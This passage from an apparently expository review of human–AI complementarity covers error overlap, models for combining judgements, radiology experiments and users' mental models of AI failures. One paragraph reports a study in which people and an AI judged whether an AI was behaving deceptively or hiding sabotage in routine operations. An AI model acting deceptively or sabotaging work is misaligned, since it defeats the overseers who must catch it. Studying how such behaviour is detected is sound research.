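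Ω = (1 − *a*)*h* − φ√[*h*(1 − *h*)*a*(1 − *a*)].

The first term is the opportunity if errors are unrelated, and the second is how much overlap reduces it. For model A, this gives 0.15 − 0.13 = 0.02. Readers can therefore calculate the opportunity from any study that reports both accuracies and φ.

Geirhos and colleagues used κ to compare people with image-recognition networks from 2020 or earlier. Both sorted the same pictures into 16 categories, including line drawings, silhouettes and photographs with the texture of a different object. On the pictures with swapped textures, κ was 0.33 between two people but only about 0.07 between a person and a standard network. The networks' errors overlapped far more with each other, with κ as high as 0.79 between two networks of different designs. The errors of more recent language models also overlap more with each other than with people's. Shi and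 colleagues compared the majority answers of three-person committees with those of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The error correlation was 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between the two models. The tasks and measures differ too much to tell whether AI errors have become more human since 2020.

*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists differences in goals, information, experience and ways of reasoning that might lead a person and an AI to fail on different cases. A hospital's model may predict the cost of a patient's care while the doctor is judging how ill the patient is. The model may have learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever meet, but the doctor can see the patient in person. When both rely on the same evidence, their errors are more likely to coincide.

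### Accuracy gaps and correlated judgements

Low overlap between human and AI errors helps less when one party is much weaker than the other. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out how overlap trades off against this gap in accuracy. They took 1,200 photographs of 16 kinds of things, such as bears, boats and ovens, and distorted each at four levels of noise. 145 people made 28,997 classifications of the images and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks, with varying amounts of training on noisy pictures, classified the same images.

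Their statistical model combines two separate answers into one. It works as follows:

1. For each image, the person and the network each have a hidden score for every label. The correct label's score is higher on average.
2. The two parties' scores are correlated to a degree ρ, so a label that looks plausible to one tends to look plausible to the other.
3. The network reports a probability for all 16 labels. The person picks one label, with some randomness, and gives a confidence rating.
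4. The researchers fit the model to images whose labels they know. For a new image, it works backwards from the two reports to the most probable label.

The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. On some images, all six people who saw them were right and confident, while at most one network was right. On others, most networks were right and nearly all the people were wrong.

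Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" in an unusual sense. They ask whether a person and a network together beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, so their results are mainly about whom to ask for a second opinion. Let *s* be a party's signal, meaning how far the correct label's average score stands above the others, relative to the spread of the scores. If the spread is the same for both parties, the signal of the best possible combination is given by

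*s*<sub>team</sub>² = (*s*<sub>H</sub>² + *s*<sub>AI</sub>² − 2ρ*s*<sub>H</sub>*s*<sub>AI</sub>) / (1 − ρ²),

and accuracy rises with *s*<sub>team</sub>. With correlations close to those in the experiment (0.33 for the mixed pair, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two networks), the mixed pair wins only if the parties are fairly well matched. A network weaker than the person needs at least 79% of the person's signal, and a person weaker than the network needs at least 72% of the network's. If the person's and network's scores were uncorrelated, these minimums would fall to 48% and 41%. The experiment showed the same pattern: adding AlexNet, the weakest network, to a person did not always beat adding a second person.

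The formula can also be used to compare the team with its own members. Subtracting the AI's squared signal leaves

*s*<sub>team</sub>² − *s*<sub>AI</sub>² = (*s*<sub>H</sub> − ρ*s*<sub>AI</sub>)² / (1 − ρ²).

The gain is never negative, so an ideal combination never does worse than the AI alone. But the gain is zero when the person's signal is ρ times the AI's. At a correlation of 0.4, a person with 40% of the AI's signal adds nothing, even though they are sometimes right when the AI is wrong.

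Combining two judgments ideally requires both parties' scores and the correlation between them, and a radiologist looking at a marked scan does not have all this information. Confidence ratings supply part of it. On the noisiest images, combining only the chosen labels gave an average accuracy of 63.6%. Adding both parties' confidence, and a correction for the labels each tended to confuse, raised it to 74.8%.

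### Limits on combining answers

Three theoretical papers describe conditions under which combining a person and an AI can't help, or can't be relied on to help. None rules out complementarity in general, because each makes assumptions that a real team may not meet.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types, and the human and the algorithm each have a constant loss on each type. They assume that the team's loss on a type depends only on these two losses and lies between them. The team's loss is then a weighted average of the two, with a weight *w* on the human's loss that can vary by type.

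Under these assumptions, a team that gives the person the same weight on every type can't be complementary. Its overall loss is *w* times the person's plus (1 − *w*) times the AI's, so it can't be lower than both. Complementarity is also impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every type, as with model C, or if each party's loss is the same on every type.

Their example is a doctor who grades the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 and is off by 0.75 grades on average. An algorithm is off by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient:

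| | Doctor's loss (type 1, type 2) | Algorithm's loss (type 1, type 2) | Weight on doctor (type 1, type 2) | Team's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Scenario 2 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Scenario 3 | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

In scenario 1, the doctor trusts the algorithm on the wrong patients, and the team does worse than either member alone. In scenario 2, the doctor trusts it on the right patients, but the team still does slightly worse than the algorithm alone. In scenario 3, the weights and average losses stay the same, but the doctor's and the algorithm's strengths differ more, and the team does better than either alone.

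Donahue and colleagues turn this into a general condition. When the AI is better on average, the team is complementary exactly when

Cov(*w*, AI's loss − person's loss) > (person's average loss − AI's average loss) × average *w*.

The left side is the covariance, which is large when the person gets more weight on the types where the AI does relatively badly. The right side is the loss from giving any weight to the weaker party, which is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 in scenarios 2 and 3. The covariance exceeds this loss in scenario 3, where it is 0.175, but not in scenario 2, where it is 0.100.

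A doctor and an algorithm can complement each other even when both find the same type of patient harder. In another example, type 1 is harder for both. The doctor's losses are 1.48 on type 1 and 0.02 on type 2, and the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47. With the same weights, the team's average loss is again 0.45. But under these assumptions, there is always at least one type of case on which a complementary team does no better than the person alone. In scenario 3, the doctor's loss on type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46 when the algorithm is added.

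These results need not hold if the team gives more weight to whichever party is better on the case at hand, or if the parties' errors cancel out. For example, if the true grade is 3, the doctor gives a 4 and the algorithm gives a 2, their plain average is exactly right. The team's loss is then below both parties' losses, which the model rules out by assumption. The result on fixed weights is therefore more relevant to yes-or-no decisions than to numerical estimates.

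*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that confidence alone is not enough to decide whether to trust the human or the AI. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions on which each party gives a probability of "yes" and is calibrated, meaning that when it says 90%, the answer is yes 90% of the time. Any fixed rule that makes decisions from these probabilities alone must sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party.

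A small example with 45 cases shows how this can happen:

| Cases | Person's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| 4 | 90% | 20% | No |
| 4 | 20% | 90% | No |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | Yes |

Both parties are perfectly calibrated, and each is right on 40 cases. But following the more confident party gives the wrong answer on all eight disagreements, so the team is right on only 36. Averaging the probabilities does no better, because the average of 90% and 20% is 55%, so the team still answers "yes". Each party's 90% estimates are reliable across all the cases where it gives them, but not across the few where the other party gives 20%.

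Someone who had studied past cases would notice that the answer is always "no" when the two parties disagree, and would get 44 of the 45 right. Peng and colleagues therefore see data on how the parties' answers relate to each other and to the truth as one way to avoid the problem. Another is independence between the parties' predictions, which nobody can guarantee for a person and an AI. It is also always safe to follow a calibrated party that gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. This suggests letting one party decide and the other override only obvious mistakes.

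The theorem is about guarantees that hold in every possible situation, so a rule that fails in one clinic may still work well in another. It also doesn't cover cases where a doctor looks at the scan again before settling a disagreement. Campagner and colleagues make this point about their own theory, in which the final decision can depend on details of the case as well as on the two answers.

In the most recent of the three papers, *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that above a certain error correlation, no rule that uses only the two parties' answers and confidence can beat the better party. They assume that each party's signals follow a bell curve. For two equally accurate parties, they put the limit at roughly the parties' accuracy, so two radiologists who are each right 80% of the time would need an error correlation below about 0.8 for such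 a rule to beat either one alone.

That figure is doubtful. The approximation holds only for accuracies near 50%. At 80% accuracy, the paper's fuller formula gives a limit of 3.2, but a correlation can't exceed 1. The claim also seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' formula, in which two equally strong parties gain something at any correlation below 1.

Guo and colleagues analysed 4,000 human–AI pairs from the noisy-image experiment. Pairs with a correlation below their limit, about 0.2 for a task with 16 categories, gained 4.2% on average. Pairs above it gained 0.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The theory doesn't cover teams that discuss a case and reach a new answer. One example may be Riedl and Weidmann's experiment, where people who chatted with a language model improved even on questions the model couldn't solve alone.

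### Does opportunity shrink as AI improves?

Opportunity can't exceed the AI's error rate, because it counts only cases the AI gets wrong. If an AI is right 98% of the time, even a perfect colleague can add only two percentage points. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) excluded one set of factual questions from its routing experiments because OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answered 98.3% of them correctly. Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which their screening models scored below 70%, so the opportunity they measured is probably larger than on typical tasks.

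Even on the tasks that Xu and colleagues kept, people had only modest room to improve on the model's answers. GPT-5 mini was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the majority answer of a small group of people was right on 49.9%. If their errors had been unrelated, people would have been right and the model wrong on about 15% of questions. The actual figure was 8.9%, because many questions the model got wrong were also hard for people. Routing questions by confidence raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, and the study was too small to distinguish this from no gain. GPT-5 mini was a small model even in 2025, and the best models of late 2026 would make fewer errors on the same questions, leaving people less to correct.

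One reply is that people give better AI systems harder work, so the error rate on the tasks that matter may not fall. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, add that an AI can be better than people overall but worse on a group of cases that people can identify. In their experiment, an AI with a search engine checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual accuracy. It was right on 87.7%, against 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be somewhat smaller on new ones.

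Harder tasks don't necessarily create more opportunity, because opportunity also can't exceed the person's accuracy, which falls as tasks get harder. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, GPT-5 mini was right on 19.3% of the questions that Xu and colleagues used. This left a lot of room for improvement, but the majority answers of their participants were right on only 12.5%. The participants were members of the public, and specialists could presumably have corrected more of the AI's errors. If AI is used on problems that specialists can't solve either, the opportunity will shrink again unless people get help checking the answers.

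Another reply is that the remaining errors may be few but very costly. Imagine an AI that makes ten mistakes in 1,000 cases, eight of which cost $1,000 each and two of which cost $100,000 each. A person catches the two expensive mistakes but also wrongly overrules the AI on five other cases, at $1,000 each. The team now makes 13 mistakes instead of ten, but the total cost falls from $208,000 to $13,000. The results of Donahue and colleagues still hold when errors are weighted by cost.

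This reply works only if people can catch the serious errors. Xu and colleagues found some encouraging evidence in tests of whether an AI was behaving deceptively, where a missed warning could be serious. In two of the three tests, human and AI errors overlapped less than elsewhere. People tended to notice manipulation and signs of everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. But on the deception tests, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so it couldn't help people decide which cases to check.

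## When the human and the AI rely on the same evidence

Information overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already holds. It differs from error overlap, which describes where the two go wrong. If a radiologist and a program look at the same mammogram and notice the same things in it, the information overlap is 100%, and the program's advice contains nothing new to her. The overlap stays at 100% even if she has also examined the patient and so knows more than the program, because the measure counts only the AI's evidence.

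A human and an AI that rely on much of the same evidence tend to make many of the same mistakes, but not always. In the noisy-image experiment described earlier, people and networks saw identical pictures and still made many different mistakes. A human and an AI can also fail on the same case when their evidence differs. For example, a doctor who listens to a patient and a program that reads the scan may both miss a tumour that causes no symptoms and is too small to show up on the scan.

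### Different information and different abilities

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, trace differences between human and AI answers to two sources. The first is information, which one side may have and the other lack. For example, a radiologist may have read patient records that the AI hasn't seen, and a driving assistant may have laser sensors that the driver lacks. The second is ability, since a human and an AI can process the same information differently. The researchers ran an online experiment on each source.

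In the first experiment, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses. For each house, they gave their own estimate, saw the AI's, and then gave a final estimate. Both the participants and the AI had the address, the size and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. About half of the participants also saw a photograph of the house, which the AI did not have.

In the second experiment, 144 people identified 15 noisy images, so they and the AI had the same information. Half worked with an ordinary image-recognition network, and half with one trained to do well on images that people find hard. Each network got four of the 15 images wrong, but not the same four.

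| | Average error, people alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, no photograph | $251,282 | $163,080 | $160,095 |
| House prices, with photograph | $200,510 | $163,080 | $148,009 |
| Images, ordinary network | 30.0% | 26.7% | 24.7% |
| Images, network trained on hard images | 29.5% | 26.7% | 14.6% |

All four teams did better than either member alone, although the $2,985 gain without photographs could easily be due to chance. Participants with photographs also achieved a larger share of their possible gain. If they had always picked the closer of the two estimates, their average error would have been $61,970 lower than the AI's, and they achieved 45% of that reduction. Participants without photographs achieved 34% of a possible $42,995. Both groups lost about $12,000 of what they had gained, mainly by making good AI estimates worse.

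The photograph gave people different information and made them much better at the task, so the two effects are hard to separate. The image experiment has less of this problem, since people working alone were about equally accurate in both groups. Hemmer and colleagues found that opportunity, the share of cases on which only the person was right, rose from 6.4% with the ordinary network to 24.8% with the second network. People used 58% of this opportunity with the ordinary network and 89% with the second. They also rejected more correct advice from the second network, which lowered their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, compared with 2 for the ordinary one.

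The size of that gain depends on how the researchers chose the images. They picked 15 on which the two networks were equally accurate but made different errors. On the full test set, the network trained on hard images was wrong 33.75% of the time and the ordinary one 26.66%. A developer who wanted the more complementary network would therefore have had to accept a higher error rate.

### Broken legs and how to test for them

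In Meehl's broken-leg example, a formula predicts whether someone will go to the cinema without taking into account that they have just broken a leg. This is an extreme difference in information, because that one fact outweighs everything in the formula. Such facts are often missing from models because they are rare. Few people in any dataset of cinema visits will have just broken a leg, so nobody records it and the model can't learn how it affects visits.

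Rare facts add little to average accuracy, even if they are decisive when they occur. Suppose the formula is right on 900 of 1,000 evenings, and a broken leg explains five of its 100 errors. A friend who overrides it on those five evenings raises the number of correct predictions to 905. But if he also overrides it on 20 ordinary evenings that he mistakes for special ones, he will typically correct two errors and create 18 new ones. That leaves 889 correct predictions, fewer than the formula makes alone. The example supports overriding a model because of a definite fact that it lacks, but gives much less support to overriding it because of a general sense that a case is unusual.

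Can a hospital tell whether its doctors really know things that its algorithm doesn't? Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for human expertise*, proposed a statistical test. It works by comparing patients who look the same to the algorithm:

1. Find pairs of patients whose records match on everything the algorithm receives. No algorithm could tell them apart from those data.
2. Check how well the doctor's predictions match what happened to each patient.
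3. Swap the doctor's two predictions within randomly chosen pairs, check again, and repeat this many times.
4. If the real predictions fit better than nearly all of the swapped ones, the doctor is using something that is missing from the data.

In 200 pairs where one patient got worse and the other didn't, a doctor who guessed at random which patient would get worse would be right in about 100 pairs, give or take 14. A doctor who is right in 130 almost certainly knows something the algorithm doesn't, even if the algorithm is more accurate overall. Exact matches are scarce in real records, so the test usually has to rely on close ones. A doctor may then seem to add something by using small differences that the algorithm could also have used.

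Alur and colleagues extended the idea in 2024. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes the extended method as finding groups of cases that one party can't tell apart, such as X-rays that look alike to every available model, and using the other party's predictions for those cases. A doctor who can tell the X-rays apart may have extra information or may be better at reading them, so the extended method can detect differences in ability as well as in information.

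Passing either test shows that the doctor has something to add, but whether she does better with the AI's advice depends on how she combines it with her own judgment.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues give the example of a rare disease that doctors treat only if they are confident enough of the diagnosis. To see what can go wrong, suppose one patient in 100 has the disease, and the doctor treats anyone who is more likely than not to have it. Her examination of a patient multiplies the odds of disease by 20, from 1:99 to 20:99, which is a probability of 17%. The AI's analysis, taken alone, also multiplies the odds by 20.

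If the AI relied on different evidence, the doctor should multiply the odds by 20 twice. This gives odds of 400 to 99, a probability of about 80%, so she is right to treat. Neither the doctor nor the AI could have justified treatment alone, so the AI is more useful to this doctor than it would be by itself.

But suppose the AI based its analysis on the same test results the doctor has already considered. Then the probability is still 17%. If she multiplies the odds by 20 again, she will believe it is 80% and treat a patient who is probably healthy. Treating two opinions based on shared evidence as if they were independent is called correlation neglect. Economists documented it in experiments on how people form beliefs and make financial decisions before anyone applied it to AI advice.

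Amin and colleagues express the benefit of advice as a difference:

benefit of AI advice = value of its new information − loss from using it badly.

The first term is never negative, because a fully rational person can ignore advice that contains nothing new. Advice does harm when the second term is larger than the first. More overlap usually shrinks the first term, and it also increases the second for people who neglect the overlap.

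### A model of overlap and trust

The same six researchers, five of them at MIT, later published a fuller version that adds trust and estimates from real users. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, set it up as follows:

1. A question has two possible answers, "yes" and "no", which are equally likely at the start. Many cues, or pieces of evidence, bear on it. Each points towards the right answer on average, but any one of them can mislead.
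2. The person holds some of the cues and the AI holds some. Information overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person also holds.
3. Each party adds up its cues to get a score, the logarithm of the odds that the answer is "yes". A party's capability, τ, measures how informative its cues are in total. Alone, the party is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean.
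4. The person sees both scores, gives each a weight and answers "yes" if the weighted total is positive.

A cue can be a fact or something a party notices, such as a relevant principle of physics, so the model doesn't separate information from ability.

The weights depend on two traits of the person, awareness and trust. Awareness is how much of the overlap they allow for, from 0 (full correlation neglect) to 1 (full correction). Trust multiplies the weight on the AI's score, so a person with a trust of 1 takes the score at face value and a person with a trust of 0.5 gives it half the weight. A fully rational user has an awareness of 1 and a trust of 1.

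A user with full neglect and full trust just adds the two scores together. The team's accuracy is then

Φ( (τ<sub>H</sub> + τ<sub>AI</sub>) / √(2(τ<sub>H</sub> + τ<sub>AI</sub> + 2λτ<sub>AI</sub>)) ).

The term 2λτ<sub>AI</sub> is the cost of double counting. When a shared cue is misleading, it pushes both scores the wrong way.

Take a person with a capability of 1, who is right 76.0% of the time alone, and an AI with a capability of 0.3, which is right 65% of the time. With no overlap, the formula gives Φ(1.3/√2.6), or 79.0%. With 90% overlap it gives Φ(1.3/√3.68), or 75.1%, so the person would do better without the advice. The table adds three variations:

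| AI's accuracy alone | Overlap | User | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0% | Full neglect, full trust | 79.0% |
| 65% | 90% | Full neglect, full trust | 75.1% |
| 59% | 90% | Full neglect, full trust | 75.4% |
| 65% | 90% | Full neglect, half trust | 75.8% |
| 65% | 90% | Fully rational | 76.1% |

At 90% overlap, improving the AI's accuracy from 59% to 65% slightly lowers the team's, because the user has more evidence to double-count and little of it is new. Both effects are small. The advice reduces the user's correct answers by about nine in 1,000, and improving the AI reduces the team's by about three. A fully rational user is never harmed, but at this overlap gains less than one correct answer in 1,000 because the AI has so little to add.

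If the AI keeps improving past 65%, the team's accuracy starts to rise again. Kong and colleagues work out where each arrangement is best. Besides complementarity, there can be impairment, when the person alone is the most accurate, and automation, when the AI alone is. For the same person, with full neglect and full trust, the boundaries are:

| Overlap | Person alone is best if the AI's accuracy is | Team is best if it is | AI alone is best if it is |
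|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | any level | – |
| 50% | – | below 82% | above 82% |
| 75% | below 69% | 69% to 78% | above 78% |
| 90% | below 74% | 74% to 77% | above 77% |
| 100% | below 76% | – | above 76% |

As overlap grows, the range in which the team outperforms both the person and the AI narrows from both ends. Even within that range, the gain can be tiny. At 90% overlap, the team's lead over the person stays below one percentage point until the AI alone overtakes the team.

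Lower trust has mixed effects. If the user gives the AI's score half its weight, advice at 90% overlap stops being harmful once the AI is right 71% of the time, instead of 74%. But at 50% overlap, the AI alone outperforms the team from 80% accuracy instead of 82%, because the user underuses good advice. Encouraging people to trust AI more could therefore hurt those whose AI is weak and mostly repeats what they know. In the model, raising trust towards 1 never lowers accuracy when the AI is at least as capable as the person.

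Building a bigger AI doesn't reduce overlap if the AI just picks up more cues at random from a fixed pool. A person who holds 40% of the cues in the pool will, on average, also hold 40% of the AI's cues, however many the AI has. Kong and colleagues suggest training AI systems to supply what people lack. In the example, cutting the overlap from 90% to zero raises the team's accuracy by almost four points without making the AI any more accurate.

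They also conclude that automation eventually becomes the better option whenever there is any overlap and users keep neglecting it. This assumes that people never get better at using AI. Amin and colleagues point this out too, and say that learning to use AI well would move the threshold for automation outwards. The model's bell curves come from adding up many modest cues, so it suits everyday evidence better than it suits broken legs, which are single rare facts that settle the matter.

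### Estimates from chatbot users

Kong and colleagues then estimated awareness and trust from ChatBench, an existing dataset in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with a chatbot's help. They used 2,199 answers from 315 people who worked with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, both released in 2024. People were right 61% of the time alone and 82% with help. Those with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, less than the 88.4% that GPT-4o achieved alone. Those with Llama reached 79.5%, which was not significantly different from the 78.7% that Llama achieved alone.

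Estimated trust was 0.285 (confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322), and a second method gave 0.254, so users gave the AI about a quarter of the weight that a rational user would. They may not have distrusted it, however. The researchers measured the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right in up to 50 attempts, and users never saw those attempts. Someone who reads one confident answer can't tell whether the AI would give it 50 times out of 50 or only 30.

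Kong and colleagues describe awareness of overlap as weakly identified, meaning the data don't determine it precisely. One method put it at 0.315 and the other at 1, the highest possible value, though they do reject a value of exactly zero. The estimates of overlap itself are also uncertain. Their preferred method gives 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, while the other gives 48% and 37%, which reverses the order. By the preferred method, overlap was about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning.

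On any of these figures, double counting was probably not a serious problem for these users. With a trust of 0.285, the model predicts harm only when overlap is above 86%. Ignoring good advice did more harm, at least with GPT-4o. When a person and GPT-4o disagreed, the person went with GPT-4o 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's confidence and GPT-4o's record on the question, went with GPT-4o 92% of the time. The rule raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone.

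The same kind of rule made the Llama teams 1.4 points worse. Unlike the rule, people could read Llama's answers and judge the reasoning.

### Radiologists with and without AI advice

The best evidence from professionals comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The AI, a 2019 algorithm trained on 224,316 X-rays, gave a probability for each of several conditions. It never used patients' clinical histories.

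The researchers varied two things separately: whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, and whether they saw the clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This made four conditions, all with the X-ray. Each radiologist took part in one of three versions of the experiment:

- **Different patients in each condition.** Radiologists read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
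- **The same patients in every condition.** Radiologists read 60 patients four times, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones.
- **Without AI, then with it.** Radiologists read 50 patients without the AI's probabilities and then read them again with the probabilities on the screen.

The second and third versions show how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changes when the AI's opinion is available. The first version guards against people remembering their earlier answers.

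The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, even though they moved their own probabilities towards the AI's. The predictions helped when the AI was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident. Clinical histories did improve accuracy, so radiologists can use information that this AI lacks.

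To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists update their beliefs. In simplified form,

log odds after advice = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds before advice).

A rational radiologist would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to her. In the version of the model that fitted best, radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement (*b* < *d*) and wrongly treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen, though both came from the same X-ray.

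The second error, double counting, explains the harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if people's only error were giving the AI too little weight, its advice would still always help. Double counting can make the advice harmful for some combinations of human and AI evidence. The radiologists made this mistake even though the researchers had told them that the AI used only the X-ray and had shown them 50 examples of its output. General distrust doesn't seem to explain the mistake either, because only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

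The absence of any average gain is slightly at odds with the MIT model. In that model, a more capable AI always raises a person's accuracy unless the overlap is complete, and this AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. But the predicted gain can be very small. At 90% overlap, someone who is right 76% of the time and gives 30% of full weight to an AI that is right 77% of the time would gain about half a percentage point. An experiment could easily miss an effect of that size.

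There are two reasons for caution about the radiology results. First, accuracy here means agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test. Those specialists had the clinical histories, which may partly explain why radiologists came closer to their answers when given the same histories. Agarwal and colleagues report that their results hold under several other ways of setting the standard. Second, the AI is old. In the Swedish screening trial described earlier, AI support helped radiologists find more cancers, but that software also decided how many radiologists would read each scan.

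Agarwal and colleagues used their results to work out who should handle each case, including the cost of a radiologist's time in the calculation. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who did not see its prediction. Few cases went to a radiologist with AI advice. Many more would have gone to one if radiologists had correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own assessment, so training might change who should handle each case. It is less clear what to teach them, because the experiment can't show whether they reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI works.

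## The user's mental model of when the AI fails

In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI's predictions made radiologists' judgments better for some patients and worse for others. To benefit from such advice, a user needs some idea of which cases the AI gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues call the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong the error boundary. They write it as a function *f* that takes a case *x* and the AI's recommendation *h*(*x*), and returns "true" if the recommendation is correct and "false" otherwise. The decision boundary instead divides the cases the AI labels positive from those it labels negative. For example, a mammography program's decision boundary separates the scans it flags from those it clears, while its error boundary separates the scans it labels correctly from its false alarms and missed cancers.

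The user's mental model is her belief about where the error boundary lies. In its simplest form, it is a function *m*(*x*′) that maps what she can see of a case, *x*′, to a decision about whether to trust the AI on that case. What she sees may differ from the AI's input. A fuller mental model would give a probability that the AI is right, taking into account its answer and confidence.

### Knowing how an AI works

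A user's mental model of the error boundary, meaning which cases the AI gets right and which it gets wrong, differs from her general trust in the AI. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and the 20 it gets wrong all share an obvious feature. A user who knows only that it is right 80% of the time trusts it the right amount overall, but she doesn't know which 20 cases to check.

A mental model of when the AI fails also differs from an understanding of how it works. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether understanding how an AI works makes people better at supervising it. The researchers asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter with an assistant that suggested the next sentence. They planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the suggestions. Before writing, half the participants watched a video of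 about four minutes on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a longer video that also explained how a language model produced the suggestions and how the user's text and instructions affected them.

People who had learned how the assistant worked left more mistakes in their letters (*d* = 0.67). They also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, even though participants in both groups had noticed that the suggestions contained mistakes. Rismani and colleagues suspect that understanding the system made people too confident in it.

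This experiment was small, and a pilot with eight people had the opposite result, with faulty suggestions making up 11% of those the better-informed group accepted and 22% of those the other group accepted. Neither video told people where the assistant would fail, and knowing how a language model works couldn't help anyone predict mistakes the researchers had planted. That knowledge might help more with mistakes the model makes by itself. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a user who can explain a system can also supervise it.

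### What makes an error boundary easy to learn

Bansal and colleagues describe two properties of an AI's error boundary and one property of the task that affect how easily people learn when the AI fails.

A parsimonious error boundary is simple to describe. For example, if an AI that predicts whether patients will return to hospital fails only on older patients with high blood pressure, its boundary is more parsimonious than if it also failed on younger patients with low blood pressure. The researchers measure parsimony by counting the literals and conjunctions in the rule that describes the failures. A literal is a single condition, such as "older", and a conjunction is a group of conditions joined by "and". The simpler rule here has one conjunction of two literals, and the other has two such conjunctions.

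Stochasticity is the amount of chance in the boundary. If the AI always fails on young patients with low blood pressure and never fails on anyone else, its boundary is non-stochastic. If it gets 10% of those young patients right, the boundary is more stochastic, because the rule no longer fully separates errors from correct answers. This can happen because the developers preferred a simpler model that gets some borderline cases wrong, or because the outcome depends on things nobody recorded. It can also happen because the AI uses data the user can't see. Two patients may look the same to a doctor but differ in the AI's data, so the AI seems to her to fail at random.

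Task dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case. More features may make the AI more accurate, but they also give the user more possible rules to consider. If objects have three features, such as size, colour and shape, and each feature has two values, there are 12 possible rules of the form "small and red". With five such features, there are 40.

### The assembly-line game

To test these ideas, Bansal and colleagues ran a game in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, checked objects on an assembly line for defects. In each round, an AI named Marvin recommended an answer. The worker could accept it or press a "compute" button, which supplied the right answer but earned nothing:

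| | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worker accepts | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| Worker computes | 0 | 0 |

After each choice, the worker saw the result and the payment. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random so that nobody could learn to spot defects unaided. Workers could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin failed. This design removes differences in expertise from the experiment, but it also makes the "human" answer always right, which is rarely true of a doctor who overrides an AI.

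The researchers hired 25 workers for each condition and paid them an average of about $20 an hour. They dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. Some of those workers may have tried but failed to learn the boundary, so the results probably make learning look easier than it was.

On average, the remaining workers moved closer to the best possible choices as the game went on. In one worker's game, for example, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. She accepted its wrong answer on a small red circle and learned to override it on those. She then made several mistakes on small blue circles before learning to override it there too. After one more mistake, on a small red circle, she worked out that colour didn't matter and made no further errors. Her early rule was too narrow, but a worker can also settle on one that is too broad,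 such as "all small objects", and reject good advice.

Teams scored lower when the boundary had two conjunctions instead of one, and when the objects had more features. But with the number of features fixed, scores rose as the researchers added literals to a single conjunction. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. For example, "small red circles" is a longer rule than "circles" but covers fewer objects. A rule's length is therefore an imperfect guide to how much it will hurt a team's score.

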